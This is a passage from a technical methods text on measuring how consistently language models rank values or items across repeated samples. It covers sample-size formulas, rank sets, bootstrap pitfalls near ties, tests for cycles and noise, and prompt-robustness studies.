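The combined majorities give the order HCAF. Honesty comes before care because the first mode has the stronger preference on that pair, and autonomy comes before fairness because the second mode has the stronger preference there.

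Two modes can even produce a cycle. Suppose a quarter of the answers are HCF and the rest lean towards FCH. Of the rest, 38% rank honesty above care, 38% rank care above fairness and 28% rank honesty above fairness. Across all answers, honesty then ranks above care, care above fairness and fairness above honesty, each 54% of the time.

Chawla and colleagues argue that such mixtures explain much of the inconsistency in language models' choices. When they fitted a mixture to human answers to the runaway-car question, the largest component, with 59% of the weight, favored protecting children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored protecting doctors, executives and people crossing legally. The single ordering of Gemma 4 31B resembled the largest human component (Spearman correlation of 0.68).

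A component need not represent a set of values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of 50 American cities, Denver ranked third in two components with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in the largest component. That looks like an unstable factual error. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several modes, and that they have no evidence independent of the choices to confirm the components. In their simulations, the method recovered up to four components well but did worse with five, the most it allowed. Some of their fits were close to that limit, including one for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the moral dilemmas, so the exact number of modes in those fits is not very reliable.

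Full rankings are better than paired choices for finding modes in a short list, because a full ranking shows which preferences occur together in one answer. Four values have six pair shares, but a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models has seven unknowns (three strengths for each mode and one weight), so even unlimited paired choices could not determine them all. Before interpreting the modes, the researcher should check whether they coincide with particular wordings or list orders, in which case they only reflect a prompt effect. If the modes appear under every wording, reporting each ordering with its share is more accurate than reporting their average, since a user who asks once gets an answer from only one of them.

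### Six methods on 15,000 rankings

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* applied Borda, Copeland, Kemeny, Bradley-Terry, Plackett-Luce and Mallows to one set of rankings of five language models rather than values. Four were versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained on human preferences, with the raters selected or weighted differently for each, and the fifth was the base model without that training. GPT-5.2 ranked their answers to 3,000 questions five times per question, with the answers in a new random order each time.

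All six methods gave the same order. The study refitted the methods to 1,000 bootstrap samples, which are sets of rankings drawn at random with replacement from the original 15,000. The Kemeny and Mallows orders were the same in every refit.

The estimated gaps were less consistent. The Bradley-Terry scores imply that the version trained on all raters equally would beat the base model in 59% of comparisons, while the Plackett-Luce scores imply 65%. The closest pair was that version and one trained with more weight on raters from under-represented groups. The reweighted version won 52.0% of their direct comparisons, closer to the 52.2% implied by the Bradley-Terry scores than to the 51.1% implied by the Plackett-Luce scores.

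The reported Mallows dispersion, φ = 0.219, is almost certainly −ln φ in the notation used here. If φ were 0.219, every pair of neighbours would keep its order 82% of the time, but the closest pair did so only 52% of the time. The converted φ is about 0.80, which means that single rankings had a mean Kendall correlation of only about 0.18 with the consensus. The five rankings of the same question had a mean correlation of 0.776 with one another, so most of the scatter came from differences between questions rather than randomness in the judge.

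The 1,000 refits therefore understate the uncertainty, because they resampled single rankings and so treated five similar rankings of one question as independent evidence. For the direct win rates, the study resampled whole questions. The 95% interval for the closest pair ran from 50.6% to 53.4%, so even the narrowest lead held up, but much less securely than 1,000 refits with the same ordering would suggest.

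## How many samples does it take to establish an ordering?

How many samples an ordering needs depends mostly on its closest pair. In the invented data, 20 answers are plenty to place honesty above autonomy (19 to 1) but too few to order care and fairness (13 to 7). The calculations below assume independent samples from one prompt, so they apply to that prompt's answer distribution, not to the average over equivalent wordings.

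### One pair of values

Suppose care beats fairness with probability p, so the pairwise margin γ is p − 1/2. A common standard allows a 5% chance of reporting a preference when there is none, and asks for an 80% chance (the power) of detecting one that exists. With N samples and no preference, the share of wins has a standard error of 0.5/√N. A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore needs a share more than 1.96 × 0.5/√N away from one half. For 80% of studies to pass that line, p has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Solving for N gives

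N = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))/γ)².

| True preference | Margin | Samples for 80% power | Samples for a 95% chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.25 | 29 | 9 |
| 65% | 0.15 | 85 | 28 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 194 | 65 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 780 | 270 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 4,900 | 1,700 |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, N, so halving the margin, γ, roughly quadruples the samples needed. A good rule of thumb is 2/γ² samples.

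The last column covers the easier task of guessing the order, without showing that the preference is statistically significant. If the model's true rate of preferring care is 65%, 20 samples will show a majority for care 88% of the time, but that majority will be significant only about 25% of the time. Thirty samples are enough for a good guess at the order, but claiming that the preference exists takes about 85.

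Miller gives a similar formula for comparing two models on a benchmark, with questions and repeated answers counted separately. When a study uses several wordings, the smallest margin over 50% that it can detect with 80% power is about 2.8 standard errors. The earlier design with 20 wordings and 50 samples of each had a standard error of 0.027, so it could detect a 58% preference but would usually miss a 55% one.

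### From one pair to a whole ordering

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray from its expected value. For a pair with margin γ, the chance that N samples produce a tie or the wrong majority is at most exp(−2Nγ²). An ordering of n values contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the chance of an error somewhere is at most the sum of the chances for each pair. This second step, the union bound, holds even though the pairs in one ranking are not independent of each other. If δ is the error a researcher will accept for the whole ordering, it is enough that

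N ≥ ln(n(n − 1)/(2δ))/(2γ²),

where γ is now the smallest margin. For ten values with γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, there are 45 pairs, and N is ln(900)/0.02, or about 340 rankings. Sixteen values would need about 390, so the length of the list matters little. Halving the smallest margin to 0.05 would raise the figure for ten values to about 1,360.

The formula gives a conservative estimate because it treats every pair as if it were as close as the closest one. If only the nine neighbouring pairs had a margin of 0.1 and the others were much clearer, about 155 rankings would be enough. If the observed shares for the four invented values were the true ones, the formula would give 107 rankings, but about 30 would produce the order HCFA 95% of the time. Using the formula also requires a value for γ, which nobody knows in advance. A researcher can set it to the smallest preference worth detecting and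 accept that closer pairs may come out in the wrong order.

Adding a greedy answer, generated at temperature 0, is a poor substitute for more samples. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* combined one sampled attempt per problem with one greedy answer for 20 models on four mathematics competitions. The greedy answers made the rankings less variable and improved them on three of the competitions. But when all four were pooled, adding greedy answers lowered the mean Kendall correlation with the 80-attempt ranking from 0.87 to 0.79.

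### What the Mallows model promises

Under a Mallows model, the number of rankings needed grows logarithmically with the number of items. *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) proves this for every rule that follows the pairwise majorities whenever they form a complete order, including Kemeny and Copeland. It also proves that no rule can improve on logarithmic growth, and that Kemeny needs the fewest rankings of any rule.

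The general formula above is logarithmic too, but only if the smallest margin stays the same as the list grows. Usually nothing guarantees that, because a new value may fall very close to an old one. In a Mallows model, every pair keeps its order with probability at least 1/(1 + φ), so the margin is never below (1 − φ)/(2(1 + φ)), however long the list. With φ = 0.31, that minimum is 0.26, and the formula gives 35 rankings for four values, 50 for ten and 83 for a hundred. (The constant in the published proof is four times too small, which does not affect the logarithmic growth.)

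These numbers are too low for most lists of values. The observed margin between care and fairness is 0.15, not 0.26, which is why the general formula gave 107 rankings for four values instead of 35. Longer lists also tend to have a higher φ. For 16 values, the comparable φ is 0.62, and the formula gives about 280 rankings, compared with 57 at φ = 0.31.

Caragiannis and colleagues also show that when only the top choice is recorded, the number of answers needed to recover the full order grows exponentially with the length of the list. With ten values and φ = 0.31, the ninth value comes first in about one answer in 17,000 and the tenth in about one in 55,000, so ordering those two would take tens of thousands of answers.

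### Rank sets

A rank set is the range of positions an item may hold at a stated level of confidence. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, build rank sets from the differences between items:

1. Estimate the difference in score between every two items.
2. Put a confidence interval around each difference, wide enough that all the intervals are correct together with 95% probability.
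3. For each item, count the items that are clearly better and those that are clearly worse, meaning that the interval excludes zero.
4. The best possible rank is one more than the number of clearly better items. The worst possible rank is the total number of items minus the number of clearly worse ones.

One example ranks five American regions by how far children from poor families rise in income. Trenton comes third, but only one region is clearly above it and only one clearly below, so its rank set runs from 2 to 4. Jordan comes fourth with a much larger standard error, and its rank set runs from 2 to 5.

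These sets are simultaneous, meaning there is a 95% probability that all of them are correct. For a marginal rank set, the 95% probability applies only to one item chosen in advance, so the set needs fewer comparisons and can be narrower. A claim about a whole ordering of values needs simultaneous sets.

For the invented data, the score can be the mean rank. With six pairs to compare, each interval has to extend about 2.6 standard errors on either side instead of the usual 1.96. Honesty's mean rank is better than care's by 0.70, or 2.9 standard errors, which is enough to settle their order. Care's lead over fairness is 0.50, or 1.6 standard errors, so the order of that pair remains unsettled.

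With only 20 answers, however, this method's approximation is rough. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) develops an exact version for polls in which each person picks one party, and the *csranks* software (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) implements both versions. Exact tests on the six pair counts, corrected for multiple testing, also leave the order of honesty and care unresolved.

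| Value | Rank set from mean ranks | Rank set from exact tests |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1 | 1–2 |
| Care | 2–3 | 1–3 |
| Fairness | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| Autonomy | 4 | 4 |

The exact version is the safer one to report for a sample this small.

Rank sets of language models are often wide even with a lot of data. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) took ten models from a dataset of about 140,000 human comparisons and fitted a Bradley-Terry model whose strengths vary with the type of prompt, in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*. For coding prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 came fourth, with a rank set from 1 to 8. Grok-4 came first for prompts that demanded specific answers, and its rank set contained only first place. The confidence level applies to each set separately, and the study reports 100 sets (ten models in ten categories), so a few probably miss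 the true rank.

A narrow rank set can still be wrong if the data come from the wrong source. In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024) wanted to rank models by human preference but had mostly judgments by other language models. Rank sets built from those judgments alone often conflicted with the human ones, so they used a small set of human judgments to estimate and correct for the difference.

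### Why an ordinary bootstrap misleads near ties

Fairness ranks above care in about 5% of bootstrap resamples of the 20 invented answers and ties with it in about 7%. A model with no preference between the two would produce a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7 in about a quarter of such studies, so the bootstrap result does not make it 95% certain that care ranks above fairness.

Resampling treats the observed lead as the true one. If two values are tied, one of them will usually lead in the sample by luck, and the resamples will vary around that lead. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, prove that more data does not fix this. For two tied values, their result implies that the share of resamples that put the first value ahead of the second is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, whether there are 200 answers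 or 200,000. In one study in ten, more than 95% of the resamples would agree on an order even though the values are tied.

Mogstad and colleagues show that the chance that a bootstrap interval contains an item's true rank falls towards zero as the number of tied items grows. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) reports simulations in which simultaneous bootstrap intervals for ranks were too short unless the items were very far apart, and advises against using them.

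One remedy is to draw smaller resamples, which makes near-ties look more like ties. With 10 answers per resample instead of 20, fairness leads in 9% of resamples and ties in 15%. Hall and Miller prove that this works for a fixed set of items if the resamples grow more slowly than the data, but the right size is hard to choose. It is simpler to bootstrap only the score differences, where the bootstrap is reliable, and derive the rank sets from them.

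### Reporting a partial order or tiers

A partial order includes only the comparisons that the data settle. The exact tests show that honesty ranks above fairness, and that honesty, care and fairness all rank above autonomy. Care's place relative to honesty and fairness remains open. Of the 24 possible orders, only HCFA, HFCA and CHFA fit these results. A researcher can report HCFA as the best estimate and list the other two as compatible with the data.

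Tiers are easier to read than a table of pairs. To form them, the researcher lists the values in consensus order and draws a line between two neighbours only if every value above the line is clearly ahead of every value below it. Here the only line falls above autonomy, so honesty, care and fairness share the top tier. The tiers don't show that honesty is clearly ahead of fairness, so the table of pairs should accompany them. The earlier method of merging values with margins below 0.2 put honesty alone at the top because it used only the size of the margins and ignored their uncertainty.

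Avelar Menendez and colleagues show that tiers can disappear when the evidence is weaker. In a second analysis, they ranked five older models at different prompt lengths. For prompts of about 14 to 88 tokens, GPT-4-1106 was first, GPT-4-0613 was second, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 shared third and fourth place, and Vicuna-7b was last. For prompts longer than 1,127 tokens, any of the five could hold any position.

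Rankings that don't allow ties often separate neighbouring items without good evidence. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software package for comparing models, re-analysed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

### Spending calls on the close pairs

In adaptive sampling, researchers stop querying the model about a pair once its order is clear and use the remaining calls on closer pairs. If they run an ordinary significance test after every batch and stop at the first significant result, they will report too many false preferences.

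*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* uses a sequential test that remains valid whenever the researcher stops. In its simplest form, each of the two values has an evidence score that starts at 1. If the researcher expects the model to choose the preferred value 65% of the time, each choice multiplies the chosen value's score by 1.3 and the other's by 0.7. If the model has no preference, neither score grows on average, and the chance that a given score ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. Stopping when either score reaches 40 therefore keeps the total risk of a false preference to at most 5%.

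After 13 wins and 7 losses, care's score would be only about 2.5. If the true preference is 65%, the score takes about 80 choices on average to reach 40. A 75% preference takes about 28 and a 95% preference about 8. These figures assume the researcher expects the right percentage. In practice, the method estimates it from earlier answers, which takes somewhat more choices. For the six pairs in the example, the total is about 150 choices, compared with 510 if every pair gets 85.

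Full rankings still need fewer samples for such a short list, since 85 of them supply 85 comparisons of every pair. The adaptive method is more useful for long lists, especially when combined with a sorting algorithm. Merge sort, for example, orders 16 values with at most 49 of the 120 possible pairs. The study's method also samples prompts more often if they are likely to separate the two items, then reweights the answers to keep the target the same. It ranked language models accurately with about 7% to 22% of the full budget. However, sorting assumes that the preferences are transitive. If they form a cycle, the result depends on which pairs the algorithm compares.

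Adaptive methods do not always help. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) tried an older one that chooses comparisons by their confidence bounds, and found it almost exactly as accurate as counting wins. Many pairs stayed unresolved, the number of queries hardly fell, and the calls were hard to run in parallel.

A compromise for values is to sample in two rounds. The first round collects about 100 full rankings in parallel and calculates the rank sets. The second collects choices between the values in each unresolved pair, in batches, and applies the sequential test after each batch. The number of choices per pair needs an upper limit, because a tied pair may never reach the test's threshold. A limit of about 800 is reasonable if preferences weaker than 55% do not matter.

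A pair that is still unresolved at the sample limit is not necessarily tied, so the researcher should report the interval for its win rate. If 1,000 choices split 505 to 495, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 54%, which rules out anything more than a slight preference under that prompt. A split of 11 to 9 also leaves the order unresolved, but it is compatible with a strong preference for either value.

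## When is an apparent preference only sampling noise?

Researchers can compute a consensus ranking from any set of sampled rankings, even if the model ordered the values at random. To test whether the consensus reflects a preference, they compare the data with a null hypothesis, which describes what noise alone would produce. For repeated rankings, the null hypothesis could be that all orders are equally likely, that two particular values are tied, or that every answer is one shared order plus random errors.

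### Random rankings and tied pairs

Friedman's test checks whether all rankings are equally likely. Its statistic is m(n − 1)W, where m is the number of rankings, n is the number of items and W is Kendall's W. For the 20 invented answers, this is 20 × 3 × 0.562 = 33.7. If the model ranked the values at random, the statistic would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, exceeding 7.8 in 5% of studies and 33.7 in about two of every ten million. The answers are therefore clearly not random.

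This result gives little information about the order as a whole. A model that always put autonomy last and shuffled the other three values would score even higher, about 37. The test can also miss obvious structure. For example, the earlier mix of ten HCFA answers and ten in the reverse order has a W of 0.

Testing each pair separately is more informative. If two values are tied, each sample is a fair coin flip, and the binomial distribution gives the probability (p) of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

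| Pair | Split | p | p after Holm correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty over autonomy | 19–1 | 0.00004 | 0.0002 |
| Care over autonomy | 19–1 | 0.00004 | 0.0002 |
| Honesty over fairness | 17–3 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Fairness over autonomy | 17–3 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Honesty over care | 15–5 | 0.041 | 0.083 |
| Care over fairness | 13–7 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The correction is necessary because each of the six tests can give a false positive. If all six pairs were tied and the model made 20 separate choices for each, at least one pair would have a p-value below 0.05 in about 22% of studies. With 16 values there are 120 pairs, and if all were tied, about five would fall below 0.05. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, the method raises it to match. Honesty over care has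 the fifth smallest of the six p-values, so its p-value doubles to 0.083. If the researcher had named that pair as the only question before collecting any data, the uncorrected 0.041 would apply.

The evidence is therefore strongest for ranking autonomy last, weaker for ranking honesty first, and weakest for the order of care and fairness between them.

### Split halves and exaggerated gaps

Another common check is to split the answers in half at random and compare the two orderings. In the invented data, both halves put honesty above care in 97% of splits, and both put care above fairness in 65%. For a single pair, these figures add no information because they follow directly from the counts, 15–5 and 13–7. The check is more useful when each half contains different wordings, because agreement then shows that the order does not depend on a few prompts. As with W, a high correlation between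 the halves can hide disagreement about a close pair. For example, HCFA and HFCA have a Spearman correlation of 0.8, although they put care and fairness in opposite order.

The largest observed gap in a table of pairs is usually bigger than the true gap, because it probably comes from both a real preference and luck. If a model has no preferences among 16 values and answers each of the 120 pairs 20 times, there is about a 76% chance that at least one pair will split 16 to 4 or more unevenly.

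Reporting only significant results has the same effect. If the true preference for care is 65%, a sample of 20 answers is significant only when care wins at least 15 times. The studies that find a significant preference will therefore report an average of about 79%. A researcher can avoid this by using one batch of answers to choose the interesting pairs and a fresh batch to estimate their gaps.

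### One order plus noise

Rejecting a tie does not show that a single order lies behind the answers. To test that, the researcher fits a model with one order, simulates many data sets of the same size and checks whether the observed data look typical. The pair shares in the invented example pass this check easily because they satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. The distances are less typical, since only about one in 150 sets of 20 answers from the fitted Mallows model would contain the reversed ranking AFCH.

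Whether an apparent preference counts as sampling noise depends on how much noise the researcher allows. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) study a method that ranks the factors behind a model's prediction and often gives a different ranking when repeated. They simulated rankings from Mallows models with a range of dispersions and used the smallest average distance as the threshold for substantial disagreement. They warn that crossing this threshold does not prove statistical significance. For value rankings, estimating the dispersion from the data is better than choosing it in advance.

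Chawla and colleagues ran this kind of check on paired choices, using 1,000 data sets simulated from the items' average win rates. Strong stochastic transitivity sets a minimum for how often the top item in a set of three must beat the bottom one, and they measured the average shortfall from that minimum.

The real shortfalls exceeded the simulated ones even within a single wording and presentation order, but the size of the excess varied widely. The average excess was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. An excess of 0.02 points is too small to matter in practice, and it could come from the test itself, because average win rates only approximate the underlying scores.

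### How many cycles does noise produce?

A model that chose at random would produce cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) in a quarter of all triads (sets of three items) on average, because the three pairs in a triad have eight equally likely outcomes and two of them are cycles. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) notes that when every pair has a winner, every longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triads for cycles is enough to detect any inconsistency.

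A cycle rate below 25% rules out coin flips, but it does not show whether the remaining cycles are more than noise. With the observed shares for honesty over care, care over fairness and honesty over fairness (75%, 65% and 85%), asking about each pair once in separate conversations would produce a cycle with probability

0.75 × 0.65 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.35 × 0.85 ≈ 0.15.

A cycle rate of 15% for these three values would therefore be no sign of incoherence.

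Another measure is the smallest number of choices that would have to be reversed to remove every cycle. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) compares this number with those from 50 sets of random choices. The models were more consistent than chance under every prompt, but small prompt changes affected how consistent they were. Random choices are an easy baseline, and a fitted single order would be a harder one.

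Noise affects close pairs most. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested how often JEV, a model that compares texts in pairs, changed its choice when the two texts swapped places. Pairs in which JEV gave its choice a probability below 0.70 made up 31% of the total but 98% of the reversals, and there were no reversals above 0.95. The paper also reports 639 cycles among 82,160 triads, or 0.8%, for JEV. Pokharel and colleagues cite earlier work that found more cycles among items of similar quality. A study with many close pairs will therefore find more cycles than one with easy pairs, even if the model is the same.

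Reading token probabilities removes sampling noise. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all without reasoning. Each question described violations of two moral principles, such as loyalty and fairness, and asked which was worse. The seven principles formed 21 pairs, and each pair was tested at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 probabilities per model, or 60 sets in all.

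The majority preferences formed a complete order in 36 of the 60 sets. If coin flips had decided the 21 majorities in each set, only about one set in 400 would have had a complete order. Most of the orders were weak, however. The model gave every preference in the order a probability of at least 90% in only eight sets.

Only 13 sets were consistent with a mixture of orders without errors. This condition is very strict. For any three items it requires

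p(x,y) + p(y,z) − p(x,z) ≤ 1,

so probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.95 fail, although all three point to the same order. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum makes a similar point about people in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (2021). Someone with one fixed order who makes errors on 10% of two pairs and 30% of the third also violates the condition. Failing this test is therefore compatible with one order plus noise.

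When Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 sets for each model, four of the five models had a complete order, with physical care first and loyalty last. For at least three of them, this order matched none of the separate sets. The researchers call it an artefact of averaging. They also found that reversing the presentation order changed the ranking, or the cycles in it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Such position effects are a good reason to average over both presentation orders. The average is misleading only if a researcher presents it as the order behind each separate set.

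### Response errors and changes of preference

If someone answers the same question differently on two occasions, the cause may be an error or a real change of preference. Birnbaum's true-and-error model uses repeated questions to separate them. Each person answers every question twice in a short session, with other questions in between. The model assumes that preferences stay fixed within a session, so every reversal is an error. If errors are independent and have probability e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). A reversal rate of 18%, for example, gives an error rate of 10%. The share p of sessions in which the person truly prefers option A then follows from

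observed share of A = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

In an example from Birnbaum (2023), *Dominance and transitivity*, 75% of answers favour A, and 20% of people change their answer when asked again. If errors are equally likely in both directions, the error rate is e = 0.113 and the share of people who truly prefer A is p = 0.82. So 18% truly prefer B, although B receives 25% of answers. Without the assumption of equal errors, any p from about 0.65 to 0.85 fits the example exactly.

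The method needs some adjustment for language models. Separate calls with one prompt are independent, so there is no session in which a preference could stay fixed. If care wins 65% of the calls, two calls will disagree 45.5% of the time, and the formulas give e = 0.35 and p = 1, which treats all the variation as error, whatever its cause. Asking twice in the same conversation doesn't help, because the language model can copy its earlier answer.

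A better approach is to treat each wording as a session and sample it twice. If care wins 65% of all answers and the two samples disagree for 45.5% of wordings, the data fit a single preference for care with many errors. If the samples disagree for only 20% of wordings, the estimated error rate is 11.3%, and the model prefers care under 69% of wordings and fairness under the rest. The overall win rate is the same in both cases, so only the repeated samples can distinguish them.

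Researchers can use the model to test whether cycles are real. In the 2023 study, 220 students chose between gambles that earlier researchers had designed to produce cycles. About 9% of the students' sets of three choices were cyclic, but correcting for errors lowered the estimate to 3%. Only 41 of the 155 cycles in the first round of questions recurred in the second. In the 2021 study, 22 people answered each question 60 times, and seven of them showed evidence of real cycles at least some of the time.

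Win rates for each pair alone can hide such cycles. Suppose a person compares all three pairs many times. In a third of the sets of answers, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Another third follow the opposite cycle, and the rest follow the order XYZ. Overall, X beats Y, Y beats Z and X beats Z, each two thirds of the time. These rates fit the order XYZ, although two thirds of the sets are cyclic. To detect this in a language model, a researcher would have to ask about all three pairs in one conversation and keep the answers together.

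Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, estimates language models' errors without an answer key. The model compares each pair of texts in both orders. If each answer is wrong with probability ε, the two answers contradict each other with probability 2ε(1 − ε), as in Birnbaum's model. Without errors, the Copeland scores of N texts would be N − 1, N − 3 and so on down to 1 − N. Li measures how far the actual scores depart from this sequence as N grows, then finds the error rate that produces the same departure in simulations.

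With extra repeats, Li's method can also estimate separate error rates for when the better text comes first and when it comes second. The two rates were similar in tests of six models on texts ranging from invented words to academic abstracts. Li also shows that errors accumulate in long lists. With an error rate of 10%, the best text wins all its comparisons 53% of the time among four texts, but 4% of the time among 16. The final order can still be right, because a text can lose a few comparisons and keep its place.

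The method's main weakness when applied to values is that it assumes every pair has a right answer and the same error rate. JEV's reversals show how unrealistic a uniform error rate can be. If a model is indifferent between care and fairness, its answers will contradict each other half the time, and the method will count this as error. The method also cannot detect a mistake that the model makes consistently in both orders.

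### When noise looks like incoherence

Researchers can also mistake noise for evidence that a model's values are incoherent. The study by Ajayi and colleagues shows how hard this mistake is to rule out.

Each ladder is a set of seven statements built from an outcome in *Utility Engineering*. In one ladder, the fourth step is "A human is happy for ten minutes." Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three weaker versions, beginning with a faint flicker of contentment, and three stronger ones, ending with the most intense happiness of the person's life. GPT-5.5 ran three checks on 146 ladders, and 100 passed. Each model then compared every step of those 100 with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, with half the comparisons in each order. This took about 420,000 calls per model.

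Each combination of a ladder and a fixed statement gives a curve of seven win rates. The researchers call a curve strictly monotone if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. They treat every fall as incoherent, although a fall produces a cycle only if the fixed statement loses to one step and then beats a better one. In an example from Ajayi and colleagues, GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared the happiness ladder with saving one alligator from death. It chose the human's happiness less often at step four than at step three, and less often at step seven than at step six.

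| Model | Strictly monotone, reasoning off | Strictly monotone, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | not tested |
| Ministral-3B | 58.2% | not tested |
| Mistral Small | not tested | 59.8% |
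| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | not tested |

The average over all 16 configurations was 59.5%. Reasoning helped five of the six models tested with and without it, and GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller Mini version in both modes. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models are less coherent than Mazeika and colleagues had claimed, and that coherence does not simply increase with size. Their best argument is that the models ordered the steps correctly in 97.3% of direct comparisons on average. The models could therefore tell which step was better, but their choices between the steps and other statements did not consistently reflect that ordering.

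A test that fails a model if its curve of seven win rates dips even once is very sensitive to noise. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate a coherent curve with win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90. If these were a model's true win rates and the 20 trials at each step were independent, the observed curve would have at least one dip about 60% of the time. A model with these perfectly coherent preferences would therefore score only about 40%, well below the average score actually observed.

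Ajayi and colleagues, however, ran their trials at temperature 0, where repeats are nearly identical, so the trials were not independent. If all ten answers in each order agree, the win rate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and a dip is not sampling noise. It could still reflect a minor effect, such as a change in wording that tips a near-tie in one of the two presentation orders. The 60% figure therefore describes how the strict test would behave on independent samples, and does not estimate how many of the reported dips are false.

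The test is also biased in the other direction, because if a model prefers the fixed statement to every step of the ladder, all seven win rates are 0 and the curve passes. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose average curves were notably flat.

Ajayi and colleagues anticipate the objection that their main test is too strict, and they add several measures of the overall trend:

- The best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls explained 93% of the variation in win rates on average.
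- The Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which looks for an upward trend across the seven steps, was significant for 77% of the curves. It was significant for only 58% and 64% of the curves from Claude Opus 4.6, with and without reasoning, which fits the flatness of its curves.
- A regression on the step number and the fixed statement predicted left-out choices with an average AUC of 0.92 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). When the researchers shuffled the step numbers, the expected figure was 0.66.

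These results show that the models respond to the steps, so the low scores do not come from meaningless ladders. But they cannot show that the dips are real, because noise around a steadily rising curve would also produce a good fit, a clear trend and frequent small dips. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test treats the 20 trials as independent, which exaggerates the evidence when the trials are near copies of each other.

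In the supplement, the researchers describe a more direct check, which is to simulate new trials from the observed win rates. If fewer than half of the simulated curves are monotone, they take this as a sign of real incoherence. By that rule, their own example of a coherent curve would count as incoherent, because only 40% of the curves simulated from it would be monotone.

They also argue that noise would affect all subjects equally, whereas without reasoning the average score was 38% for personal freedom and 68% for life and species. But noise will cause more dips in a subject with more close comparisons. The two averages also come from only three and four ladders, respectively.

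A stronger test would use token probabilities for models that answer without reasoning, and independent samples at temperature 1 for those that reason. With samples, the researcher would fit the closest curve that never falls, repeatedly simulate the same number of trials from it, and count the dips in each simulation. The observed dips would be evidence of incoherence only if there were more of them than the simulations typically produce.

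## Does the ordering hold under other prompts and in behaviour?

If sampling noise has been ruled out, repeating the same prompt should produce the same ordering. The ordering may still change when researchers reword the question, give the model a role, change the format, or look at decisions instead of stated values. Agreement tends to fall with each step away from the original prompt. Some of that fall is noise, because two imprecise measurements of the same ordering also disagree.

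### Ten rankings of 140 moral statements

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, adapted the Q-sort, a psychology method in which people sort statements into columns from lowest to highest priority, with a fixed number of places in each column. Thirty-five people sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns. Twelve language models ranked the same statements from first to last, ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at 0.7, giving 240 rankings. The table shows the mean Spearman correlation between two rankings by the same model at the same temperature.

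| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 1.000 | 0.935 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.997 | 0.983 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.873 | 0.872 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.814 | 0.870 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.783 | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.733 | 0.754 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.556 | 0.616 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.555 | 0.774 |
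| GPT-5.1 | 0.484 | 0.487 |

Nine of the twelve models gave varying rankings at temperature 0, and six were more consistent at 0.7 than at 0. A ranking of 140 statements takes hundreds of tokens, so rounding differences have many chances to change it. GPT-5.1 was almost equally consistent at both settings. Similarly, *The One-Word Census* found that requesting a temperature of 0 made no difference to GPT models from GPT-5 on.

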